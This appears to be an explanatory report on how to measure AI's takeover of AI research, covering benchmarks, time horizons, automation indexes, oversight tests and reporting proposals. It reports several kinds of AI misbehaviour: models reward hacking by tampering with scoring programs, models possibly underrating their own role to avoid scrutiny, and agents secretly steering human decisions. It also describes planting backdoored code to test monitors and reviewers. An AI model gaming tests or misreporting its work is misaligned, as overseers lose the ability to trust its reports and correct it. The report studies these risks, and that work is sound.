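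Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose to measure how far AI has taken over two other functions, reviewing AI's work and making decisions. Both could still shift much further to AI. The *Technical primer*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 30 November 2026, notes that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

To test review, they suggest planting flaws in the work of AI agents, such as a code change with a hidden way in for attackers, and measuring the share that get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. Airport security in the United States does something similar by inserting fake images of weapons into screeners' X-ray feeds. Such tests probably make detection look better than it is, because people are more careful when they suspect a test.

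Pistillo and colleagues would also measure how long people take to stop a problem. In one incident at OpenAI, an automated monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it 3 minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that. A large incident could take much longer. Anthropic's staff review about 50 flagged records of AI activity a week, and at that pace 5,000 flags would take them 100 weeks. Pistillo and colleagues accept that a company could speed up in an emergency, but doubt it would be enough.

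Decisions include choosing what to research and approving consequential steps, such as an expensive training run or the release of a model. To measure how far AI chooses the research, Pistillo and colleagues would use Epoch AI's automation levels, a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, but would report them for each type of task. They would also flag any line of research in which AI leads every task, because an average can hide one. For example, if there are ten lines of research with five tasks each, AI might lead 13 of the 50 tasks, or 26%. Those 13 tasks might be scattered so that people remain involved in every line, or they might include all five tasks in two of the lines, which would then have hardly any human direction.

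Evaluators can also measure how much computing power agents can use for experiments without asking anyone for permission, because an agent can do little with good ideas if it has no chips to test them on.

For approvals, Pistillo and colleagues want companies to list the decisions they reserve for people and to report any case in which an AI agent made one anyway. Human approval may be a formality, so they also suggest submitting deliberately flawed proposals and counting how many of them people reject. They cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, participants chose the option their AI agent was secretly promoting, though some would presumably have chosen it without prompting.

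These measures suit Apollo's main concern, that people could lose control of AI systems. They are also relevant to Anthropic's separate threshold for sabotage. They are weaker evidence of research ability, because whether a company lets a model approve experiments depends on the company's caution as well as the model's ability. The tests with planted flaws measure the skill and attention of human reviewers as much as they measure the model. Anyone using these measures needs to decide which danger they want to be warned about.

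All three of the most recent proposals measure computing power. Chan and colleagues measure how much goes to a company's own agents, Sarma and colleagues how much goes to experiments that AI directs, and Pistillo and colleagues how much agents can use without permission. The same agents could score high on the first measure and zero on the last if people chose and approved every experiment.

### Proposals for mandatory reporting

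Companies now decide which of these figures to publish. Pistillo and colleagues want a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to develop a common standard. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. They suggest starting with AI's role in high-stakes decisions, attempts by models to subvert research, the distribution of computing power and the capital share.

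Even people who doubt the danger might support some reporting. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of slowing AI development would outweigh the downsides. They still call for more transparency about automated AI research, as one of a set of policies meant to have few downsides, or clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely. They also want to avoid putting more cautious companies at a disadvantage. Requiring every large developer to report would help, because a company that volunteers sensitive figures today informs its competitors and gets nothing in return.

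California has made the most detailed recent proposal by a state. Its Government Operations Agency published a report on 16 November 2026, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, and Governor Gavin Newsom presented the recommendations two days later. One recommendation would require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Pistillo and colleagues write that the agency also recommended mandatory reporting similar to Anthropic's voluntary reporting of its automation levels. Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

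Companies could disclose computing power at little cost, because they already need the figures to plan their work. Comparing the figures across companies would be harder. The state would have to define which uses count as automating AI development, and whether, for example, a model that generates training data belongs in the same category as one that designs experiments. The figures would measure how much companies use AI in research, but agents could use a large amount of computing power and achieve very little.

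The agency's other recommendations could affect how honestly companies report. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes a proposed power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement. If a high figure could lead to a cap, a company would have a reason to classify its agents' work as something else. Independent auditors could check for this, and the proposals would require them to give state regulators their unredacted findings.

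Auditors who depend on companies for access and future work may hesitate to challenge them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI laboratories. The agency recommended that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. These recommendations are not binding unless the legislature passes them into law, and legislators could not introduce new bills until they returned on 7 December.

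## What do direct tests of research ability show?

Direct tests are among the few indicators that outsiders can check. Evaluators give a model a set task under controlled conditions and score the result against a known answer or human results on the same task. In these tests, the best models often match or beat skilled researchers at improving code and running experiments when given a goal. Fewer tests measure how well models choose goals or interpret results, and models have done worse on those.

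### Engineering against the clock

RE-Bench, which Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR published in 2024, has seven open-ended engineering problems, such as making a training script run faster. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and 1 means matching a solution the designers had prepared. For comparison, 61 human experts made eight-hour attempts. The designers wanted problems on which most experts could make some progress in that time, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*.

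On RE-Bench, whether AI agents or human experts scored higher depended on the time limit. With two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the agents. The 2024 models tried ideas much faster than people but gained less from extra time. Those models are long out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

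Anthropic runs a similar test every time it releases a model. It gives the model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

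Anthropic warns that the multiple of 13 depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. It also doesn't mean that the model is 13 times as good a researcher.

A METR test shows how much the starting code matters. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR gave six models the already highly optimised code of March 2026 and let each spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5% faster. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also seemed to make gains, but these were random noise.

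METR also compared costs, estimating that volunteers had needed roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% gain, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour, though it considers this figure very uncertain. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which a model and a person achieve the same improvement. The model is the better value only below that budget. The six models' horizons were between $0 and $3,300.

A 52-fold gain in one test and a 1.5% gain in the other are therefore compatible, even allowing for the different models. The 52-fold figure is more relevant to code that nobody has spent two years tuning, which may make up much of a laboratory's everyday work. The speedrun is a better guide to research where people have already found the easy improvements.

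### Reproducing published research

Another way to test a model is to ask it to repeat existing research. CORE-Bench gives the model the code and data from a published study, and the model has to run the code and check that it produces the same findings. Anthropic reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. The practical maximum is often below 100%, because some questions are ambiguous or impossible to answer.

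PaperBench, which Starace, Jaffe and colleagues published in 2025, is harder because the model doesn't get the original code. For each of 20 machine-learning papers, the model has to read the paper, write the code from scratch and reproduce the main results. The papers' authors helped to write the marking schemes, which have 8,316 items in total, and an AI model does the marking. The best model in the original tests scored 21%. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for a doctorate in the field scored 41% after 48 hours, while the best model scored 27%. These results are from early 2025 and show little about current models.

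Someone who can't repeat an experiment is unlikely to run a new one well, so a low score on either benchmark would be evidence that a model can't do research well. A high score is weaker evidence that it can, because a model working from an existing paper doesn't have to choose the question or decide which results matter.

### Fitting a time horizon

METR puts easy and hard tasks on a single scale, the time each takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The model usually works several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

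1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to complete each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as √(2 × 8) = 4 hours long. For some tasks METR has no reliable timings and uses estimates.
2. METR connects the model to suitable tools and runs it six times on each task.
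3. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated, and the reviewers correct the scores.
4. METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. It can be written as

 chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

 where *t* is the human time for the task. METR finds the values of *h* and *k* that best fit the model's results. A larger *k* means a steeper fall.
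5. METR reads off the horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

For an imaginary model with a horizon of eight hours and *k* = 1, the curve gives these predictions:

| Human time for the task | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 89% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 4 hours | 67% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 32 hours | 20% |

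The same model has an 80% time horizon of only two hours, so a time horizon means little without its success rate. Performance also varies more from task to task than the smooth curve suggests. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

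*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

As models' time horizons grew, METR began to run out of tasks that the models couldn't do. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. But most of the tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR (2026), and only 5 of the 228 tasks in the larger set take 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

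Suppose that those five tasks each take 16 hours, and that they alone determine where the curve in the example lies. A model that completes two of them has a success rate of 40%, which gives an estimated horizon of 10.7 hours. Completing one more task raises the rate to 60% and more than doubles the estimate, to 24 hours.

METR's real estimates, which use all its tasks, have the same weakness. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported only "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. In May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. The newer models were clearly better than the older ones, but Lee notes that nobody could tell whether the apparent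 acceleration was real or a statistical accident.

METR published a new version in November 2026 with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information in reporting that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months.

### Testing judgement separately from coding

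A model could do well on all these tests by coding quickly and trying many things. Research taste, the judgement about which questions and experiments are worth pursuing, is harder to isolate. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) isolates part of it by dividing the work between two models. The model being tested describes an experiment in words, and a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs all the experimental code and reports the results. The first model then designs the next experiment.

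Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that developers can't train on them, but they published one that they had decided not to use. The goal is to select the best training set of 500 million tokens (pieces of text about as long as a short word) from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. The pool includes news articles, but also spam, cookie notices and nearly empty pages. Each attempt can last up to 120 hours and use up to 40 hours on one H100, a chip used to train AI models.

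Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, many from leading AI companies and universities. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same budgets and coding model. Each expert was paid to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. The baseline is the best human attempt on each task, so it is a higher standard than an average expert's performance.

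The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed / computing time the model needed

for the same score. Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn use the final score of the weaker one and count its whole budget. If a model needs 20 hours to reach the score that the expert ended with after 40, its multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the expert needed only 10 hours to reach the score that a model ended with after 40, the model's multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25.

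Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The leading models' multiplier had doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, versus every 14 months before that. But the quality of their final results, relative to the expert's, had doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

The two trends can differ because progress on a task tends to slow. Suppose an expert reaches 95% of their final score after 10 hours and needs another 30 for the rest. A model that ends at 95% of the expert's score has a multiplier of 0.25, while one that matches the expert has a multiplier of 1, so a score about 5% higher quadruples the multiplier. The faster trend is useful for estimating how much computing power a laboratory might save, but it doesn't show that models have a growing lead over experts in the final results they can achieve.

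The transcripts also show a weakness in the models' judgement. The best human participants began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs and later ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real.

To look for original ideas, Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the final submissions by how much they departed from published methods. It found none with a newly invented component. None of the human submissions had one either, so the result doesn't count against the models in particular. The tasks may not need that kind of originality, or 40 hours on one chip may not be enough to produce it.

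### Choosing the next experiment

Anthropic tested models' research judgement on 129 moments from early 2026 when one of its researchers, working with Claude, took a direction that turned out to be a detour. It showed various models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then decided whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

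Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human choice was poor, and says the result isn't a like-for-like comparison. When it repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. If a quarter of a researcher's decisions were poor, a model with these two success rates would beat the researcher in (0.25 × 64%) + (0.75 × 20%) = 31% of cases. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence that models are improving than that they outperform people.

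A model that proposes good experiments may still be poor at ranking them. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, gave six leading models seven recent papers on language processing and had them propose small experiments, predict the outcomes and rank the proposals. Another agent then attempted all 415 experiments, to show what the models would have missed by following their own rankings. Three AI auditors judged 194 to be sound, valuable and new. The models' top-ranked experiment was the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would have been, but there was no clear evidence that it was a better choice than the experiment the model had written down first.

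When asked to choose between two options, many models change their answer if the order is reversed. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) therefore describes a 502-question test that presents each question in both orders and gives credit only if the model is right both times. A model that always picked the first option would score 50% under ordinary marking but zero on this test.

### Whole research projects

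In April 2026 Anthropic published a demonstration in which agents running on Claude carried out a complete project in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. The agents investigated roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with one another.

The agents were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If these were 60% and 80%, reaching 70% would close half the gap. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power.

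Two people working 40-hour weeks would have spent about 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total, so the comparison partly reflects the difference in effort. Anthropic adds that the result didn't carry over cleanly to models of the size it sells, and that people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents did design every experiment themselves, so this is stronger evidence of research ability than a coding test. But the problem was unusually convenient, because results could be scored on a scale with a known bottom and top.

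METR's November update included some tasks that depend more on judgement. In one, models had to design tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

### Why the tests are losing force

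Saturation is the most obvious problem. Within fifteen months, CORE-Bench went from difficult to nearly useless for comparing the best models. A developer can still use a saturated test to check that a new model hasn't got worse, but not to find out how much better it is.

Cheating makes even an unsaturated test hard to score. A model cheats, or "reward hacks", when it gets a high score in a way the task doesn't permit, such as by tampering with the scoring program. In June 2026 METR couldn't produce a robust time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, which Metavert attributes to cheating. Suppose a model solves three tasks out of ten honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if evaluators leave out the four tasks. None of these figures is clearly right, because the model might have been able to solve those four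 tasks honestly.

Training can also make tests overestimate real-world performance. Developers can use any automatically scored task as a training exercise, so models get extensive practice at work that resembles the tests. METR (2026) concludes that evaluators could avoid this only by building more realistic exercises than the AI companies do, which is hard.

Real research is also messier than most test tasks. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the time horizon provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He points out, among other things, that software scores the tasks, few of them penalize mistakes, and none involves working with or against anyone else. METR had listed these differences itself, and it has also found that models do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when software checks it.

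METR's human times are also biased because the people it hires lack the background knowledge that a regular team member would have. A task that METR lists as two hours takes a new recruit that long, but may take an experienced colleague much less. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that using tasks with clear-cut answers biases benchmarks in the models' favour. OpenAI's figures for everyday research seem to support him, since its agents completed only 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October 2026, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

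Witkin's conclusion seems too strong if it extends to research. The tests leave out much of the job, but they measure something laboratories need, and models have improved at it enormously while the testing method has stayed fairly constant. The most doubtful step is converting test hours into working hours.

Longer tasks would be more realistic, but they are expensive. In TasteVal, a human attempt cost $9,123 on average, including computing power and pay at $119 an hour. At that hourly rate, one person working for four weeks (160 hours) would cost about $19,000. Three attempts at each of 50 such tasks would cost nearly $2.9 million before any computing costs. The work would also take at least a month, and the best models might have changed by then.

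### How far newer tests repair this

TasteVal is fairly resistant to saturation because the best possible scores are far beyond what the experts achieved. Its designers also had some success against cheating. They had Claude Opus 5.5 audit every attempt and checked by hand whatever it flagged. It flagged no final submission from the four most advanced models. However, Claude Opus 5.5 was also one of the models under test, so an independent auditor would make this finding more convincing.

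Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much the models depend on clean tasks by making versions of four tasks that hid the scoring method and the score from the model. The compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Claude Opus 4.5. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts hadn't worked under these conditions and might have done worse too, so the lower figures probably understate the models' ability relative to the experts. But a loss of about half is large enough to matter, and the experiment is inexpensive to repeat with more tasks.

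TasteVal gives the model a problem to solve, so it doesn't test the first part of research taste, which is choosing the problem. Its tasks need only one chip, and scoring typically takes less than ten minutes. A researcher at a leading company may have to decide whether to use thousands of chips for weeks to test an idea, when small experiments can't show whether it's worth doing.

METR's new judgement tasks come closer to that kind of decision, but their scores depend on the markers' opinions. A test on which no model produces anything useful also has the opposite problem from a saturated one, because two models may differ a good deal and both score zero. METR acknowledges the difficulty in the title of its own account, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

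Another approach tests people and models together. In a pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave participants eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). METR randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

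Because everyone does the same task in this design, people don't have to guess how long their work would have taken with a different model. The design also accounts for the human judgement that models still rely on. But it compares one model with another, so it can't show how much either helps compared with no AI. The pilot used a single task, and the running time of a script is among the easiest research results to check.

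## How is the share of AI research led by AI calculated?

Set tasks cover only the parts of a researcher's job that evaluators can turn into a test and score. To cover the whole job, evaluators can instead list everything that AI researchers do, judge how far AI has taken over each item, and add up the results. Anthropic used this approach to estimate how much of its AI research Claude "leads". The rating scale came from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI.

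### A list of what AI researchers do

The scale comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho. They were unhappy that forecasters mostly predict the automation of AI research by extrapolating from past data, usually whatever is easy to measure.

The essay *Situational Awareness* extrapolates the growth of "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for better algorithms, five years ahead, but this still requires a guess about how much effective compute it would take to match a top researcher. The scenario *AI 2027* instead extrapolates METR's time horizon until models become superhuman coders. Denain, Kwon and Ho object that the tasks used to measure the time horizon leave out much of what makes research difficult. Fine-tuning a small model is very different from coordinating five projects at once, with a million lines of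 code and no clear criterion for success.

Economists who study automation usually break jobs into tasks. Their standard source is O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 jobs in the American economy. Its closest match to an AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists". The first task listed for that job is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything an AI company does.

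Epoch AI therefore drew up its own list from earlier literature and brainstorming. The list has more than sixty tasks in six categories, which follow the research cycle. One category, "Run", covers carrying out training runs and operating models for the public. Its three parts, which each contain several tasks, are monitoring runs, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping the service to customers stable.

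Denain, Kwon and Ho split a task whenever AI would plausibly take over its parts at very different times. They split tasks especially finely where the work needs research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training method, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do such work.

This rule makes the list useful for spotting what AI can't yet do, but it also makes the number of tasks in a category a poor measure of how much work the category involves. If Epoch AI split one activity into ten tasks and kept another as one, a simple count would give the first ten times the weight of the second, even if researchers spent the same amount of time on both.

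The list also omits some decisions that matter for safety. Pistillo and colleagues point out that it includes choosing the next experiment and committing a lot of computing power to a project, but not decisions such as whether to relax the monitoring of AI agents. A company could let a model make that decision without changing the rating of any task on the list.

### What each automation level requires

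Epoch AI rates each task from 0 to 5. The table applies Epoch AI's definitions to an invented example, an engineer responsible for a training run that lasts several weeks.

| Level | Epoch AI's definition, in brief | What it could look like for a training run |
|---|---|---|
| AL0: not used | AI adds nothing | The engineer watches the graphs and fixes any faults |
| AL1: marginal | AI is occasionally convenient but doesn't change how people work | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means |
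| AL2: assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything | AI summarises the logs every hour, and the engineer reads the summaries and does the rest |
| AL3: collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and puts the pieces together | AI finds three possible causes of a fault, the engineer picks one, and AI writes the repair |
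| AL4: leads | AI does most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output | The engineer asks AI to keep the run healthy, looks in twice a day and approves the repairs |
| AL5: autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement | AI keeps the run healthy and nobody looks in |

Between AL3 and AL4, the person moves from directing the work to supervising it. For example, AI may write the same repair at both levels, but at AL3 the engineer chooses which fault to pursue, while at AL4 the AI chooses and the engineer can overrule it.

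The levels therefore describe a working arrangement, which depends on the company as well as the model. For example, two laboratories could use the same model for the same task, but the task would be at AL3 in the one where an engineer must choose each repair and at AL4 in the one where the model chooses. A cautious company with an excellent model could even have a lower rating than a careless company with a mediocre one. The scale measures AI's role and is only indirect evidence of its capability.

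Denain, Kwon and Ho judged for themselves how far current AI systems automate each task. They call these ratings "quite subjective" and suggest that internal tests could improve on them. They also hope that a better version would give forecasters a figure to track over time.

### From work records to a percentage

Anthropic published such a figure three months later. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released on 17 September 2026, introduced the Anthropic R&D Automation Index (the Automation Index, for short) together with measurements of how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic calls the index a prototype, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

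The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives the main steps in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

1. Anthropic sampled its internal records from July 2026, including documents and messages on Slack, its workplace chat system. From these it compiled about 15,000 tasks in model development.
2. It organised the tasks into 542 categories at several levels of detail, of which 378 are at the finest level.
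3. Claude investigated how people and AI carry out these tasks and how much of the work AI does.
4. A separate Claude model, acting as a judge, assigned the automation levels.

To turn the ratings into a single percentage, somebody also has to decide how much each task counts.

Starting from records picks up tasks that an outsider wouldn't think of when brainstorming, but it also makes the categories specific to Anthropic. Another company that followed the same steps would end up with a different list, so the two percentages would not be strictly comparable. Pistillo and colleagues note that OpenAI uses Epoch AI's task list but reports how often its agents succeed in each category, rather than automation levels.

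The sample seems large enough that sampling error is not a major concern. If Anthropic had drawn the 15,000 tasks at random and rated each one separately, the margin of error on a share of 26% would be about 0.7 percentage points. If the effective sample were instead the 378 finest categories, it would be about 4.4 points.

A bigger concern is that records cover AI's work more completely than researchers' work. An AI agent logs every step it takes, whereas a researcher may spend a morning deciding that an idea isn't worth trying and leave one line in a chat, or nothing. A sample of recorded tasks could therefore miss some of the most important human judgement and overstate the share of work led by AI.

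### What Anthropic found

By August 2026, Claude led 26% of the measured research work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher, and none of the measured kinds of work had reached AL5. That 90% includes the 26% Claude led, so Claude collaborated under close human direction on at least 64% of the work.

The Automation Index measures only AI's role in research, not the speed of that research. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, nonetheless calls these figures the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. METR assessed speed separately in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

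Pistillo and colleagues also read too much into the index when they write that its rise to 26% means companies are increasingly handing over high-level decisions, such as safety assessments, to AI. A model can lead the repair of a training run without helping decide whether the company releases the finished model. Elsewhere in their report, they say that people still set the overall direction and make the most consequential decisions.

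Forecasts that extend the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months depend almost entirely on the kind of growth they assume. If February's figure is taken as 1%, the share grew by 25 percentage points, or 26-fold. If it kept growing by 25 points every six months, it would reach 100% in about 18 months, around February 2028. If it instead kept multiplying by 26 every six months, it would get there in about two and a half months, in mid-November 2026. Two figures aren't enough to tell which kind of growth is closer to the truth, and growth often slows as a share approaches its limit.

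Anthropic plans to publish the measurements regularly. In November, Pistillo and colleagues were still citing the August figure. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, promised on 5 November that the company would share its own analysis of how fast it is progressing "in the coming weeks", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

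### The same work can give 40% or 10%

Any figure for the "share of work" depends on what counts as an equal amount of work. For example, a laboratory might have four groups of tasks, with AI leading only the first.

| Task group | Led by AI? | Share of staff time | Share of computing power | Share of recorded tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code for experiments | Yes | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Analysing results | No | 30% | 20% | 30% |
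| Carrying out training runs | No | 20% | 60% | 5% |
| Choosing experiments | No | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| **Share of work led by AI** | | **40%** | **10%** | **50%** |

All three answers are correct, but they change by very different amounts as automation spreads. If AI next takes over training runs, the share rises from 40% to 60% by staff time, from 10% to 70% by computing power, and from 50% to 55% by number of tasks. Someone who saw only one of these figures could conclude that little had changed or that almost everything had.

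Staff time is perhaps the most natural choice, because it shows how much of people's jobs AI has taken over. But it becomes misleading when automation succeeds. Suppose staff used to spend 40 of every 100 hours writing code for experiments, and now spend only 10 hours supervising the AI that writes it. Their total falls to 70 hours, so the AI-led share is only about 14%, although the same work used to take 40% of their time. An evaluator can avoid this by weighting each task by the time it would take people without AI, but someone has to estimate that time, which gets harder as fewer people do the task by hand.

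Computing power is easier to record, but it gives little weight to work that depends on thought. For example, Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in one week of July went to safety work. Anthropic cautioned that this is an imperfect measure of its attention to safety, because safety research can take a lot of time without needing as much computing power as training a frontier model.

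None of these weights reflects how much each task contributes to progress, which is what matters most for a warning of danger. Choosing experiments takes up only 10% of staff time in the example, yet a laboratory that chose badly could waste most of its computing power. Denain, Kwon and Ho write that using the ratings to forecast runaway progress would require knowing which tasks AI has to automate to set it off, but nobody has a reliable list of those tasks.

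### Claude rates Claude's work

Anthropic uses Claude both to do the research and to judge how much of it Claude does. This is understandable with thousands of tasks to rate, and using one model to investigate and another to judge may catch some mistakes. But two Claude models may also make the same mistakes, and the judge can't easily correct for evidence that the investigator missed. Pistillo and colleagues raise a similar worry about safety monitoring, that the models monitoring AI agents may share the agents' blind spots.

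Even a fairly accurate judge could distort the total. Suppose Claude leads 20 out of 100 tasks, collaborates on 70 and does less on the other 10. The judge recognises 19 of the 20 but also mistakes 7 of the 70 for tasks that Claude leads. The resulting share is 26%, nearly a third more than the true figure. The judge overcounts because Claude collaborates on many more tasks than it leads, so there are more chances to count a task wrongly than to miss one.

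The February result is some evidence that this error is not large. If 30% of the work was at AL3 in February and the judge wrongly promoted a tenth of it, the index would have shown at least 3%, but Anthropic reported less than 1%. This argument assumes that Anthropic rated both months in the same way, with equally good records, and that Claude was already collaborating on much of the work in February.

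A model might also misreport its role deliberately. Evaluators want to detect models that hide what they are doing, and such a model might underrate its own work to avoid attention. There is no sign that this happened with the Automation Index. Still, if a measure meant to warn about dangerous models relies on those models to rate themselves honestly, it is least trustworthy when a model is deceptive, which is when people most need the warning.

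Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. It also plans to have evaluators from several independent organisations monitor measurements like this one, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators could start by rating a few hundred of the tasks without seeing Claude's answers. In the example above, they would agree with only 19 of the judge's 26 high ratings and could correct the total accordingly.

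### Small improvements can cause large jumps

Anthropic's main figure counts only work at AL4 or higher, so how much it rises as AI improves depends on how many tasks are just below that level. For example, if six of ten equally important tasks are at 3.5 on a finer version of the scale and the other four are at 3.9, AI leads none of them. If every task then improves by 0.1, four of them reach 4.0 and the share led by AI rises from 0% to 40%. If every task improves by another 0.3, three times as much, the other six reach only 3.9 and the share stays at 40%.

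Something like this may explain part of the rise from February to August. If all the work that Claude came to lead was already at AL3 in February, the change raised the average level of the company's work by only about a quarter of a level. The February figure of less than 1% also would not have reflected how much work was already close to the threshold.

An average is also flawed because it treats every step on the scale as equal. The step from AL3 to AL4, where people stop making many of the detailed decisions, matters much more for oversight than the step from AL0 to AL1, which might mean that a researcher sometimes asks a chatbot to polish a summary. There is a good case for giving the step to AL4 special attention, as long as readers know that a large jump in the share doesn't require an equally large jump in ability.

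Anthropic also reports the share at AL3 or higher, which gives some idea of how much work is within one level of the threshold. But that share is already above 90%, so it can't rise much further. Publishing the share at every level each time would show whether many tasks were changing slightly or a few were changing a lot.

### Automation changes the work itself

AI's share of the work can also rise without AI taking over anything that people used to do. Suppose a laboratory carries out 100 tasks a month, of which AI leads 10. Small experiments then come to take so few resources that the laboratory runs 50 more a month that it wouldn't have bothered with before, all led by AI. AI now leads 60 of 150 tasks, or 40%, although people still do the same 90 tasks in the same way.

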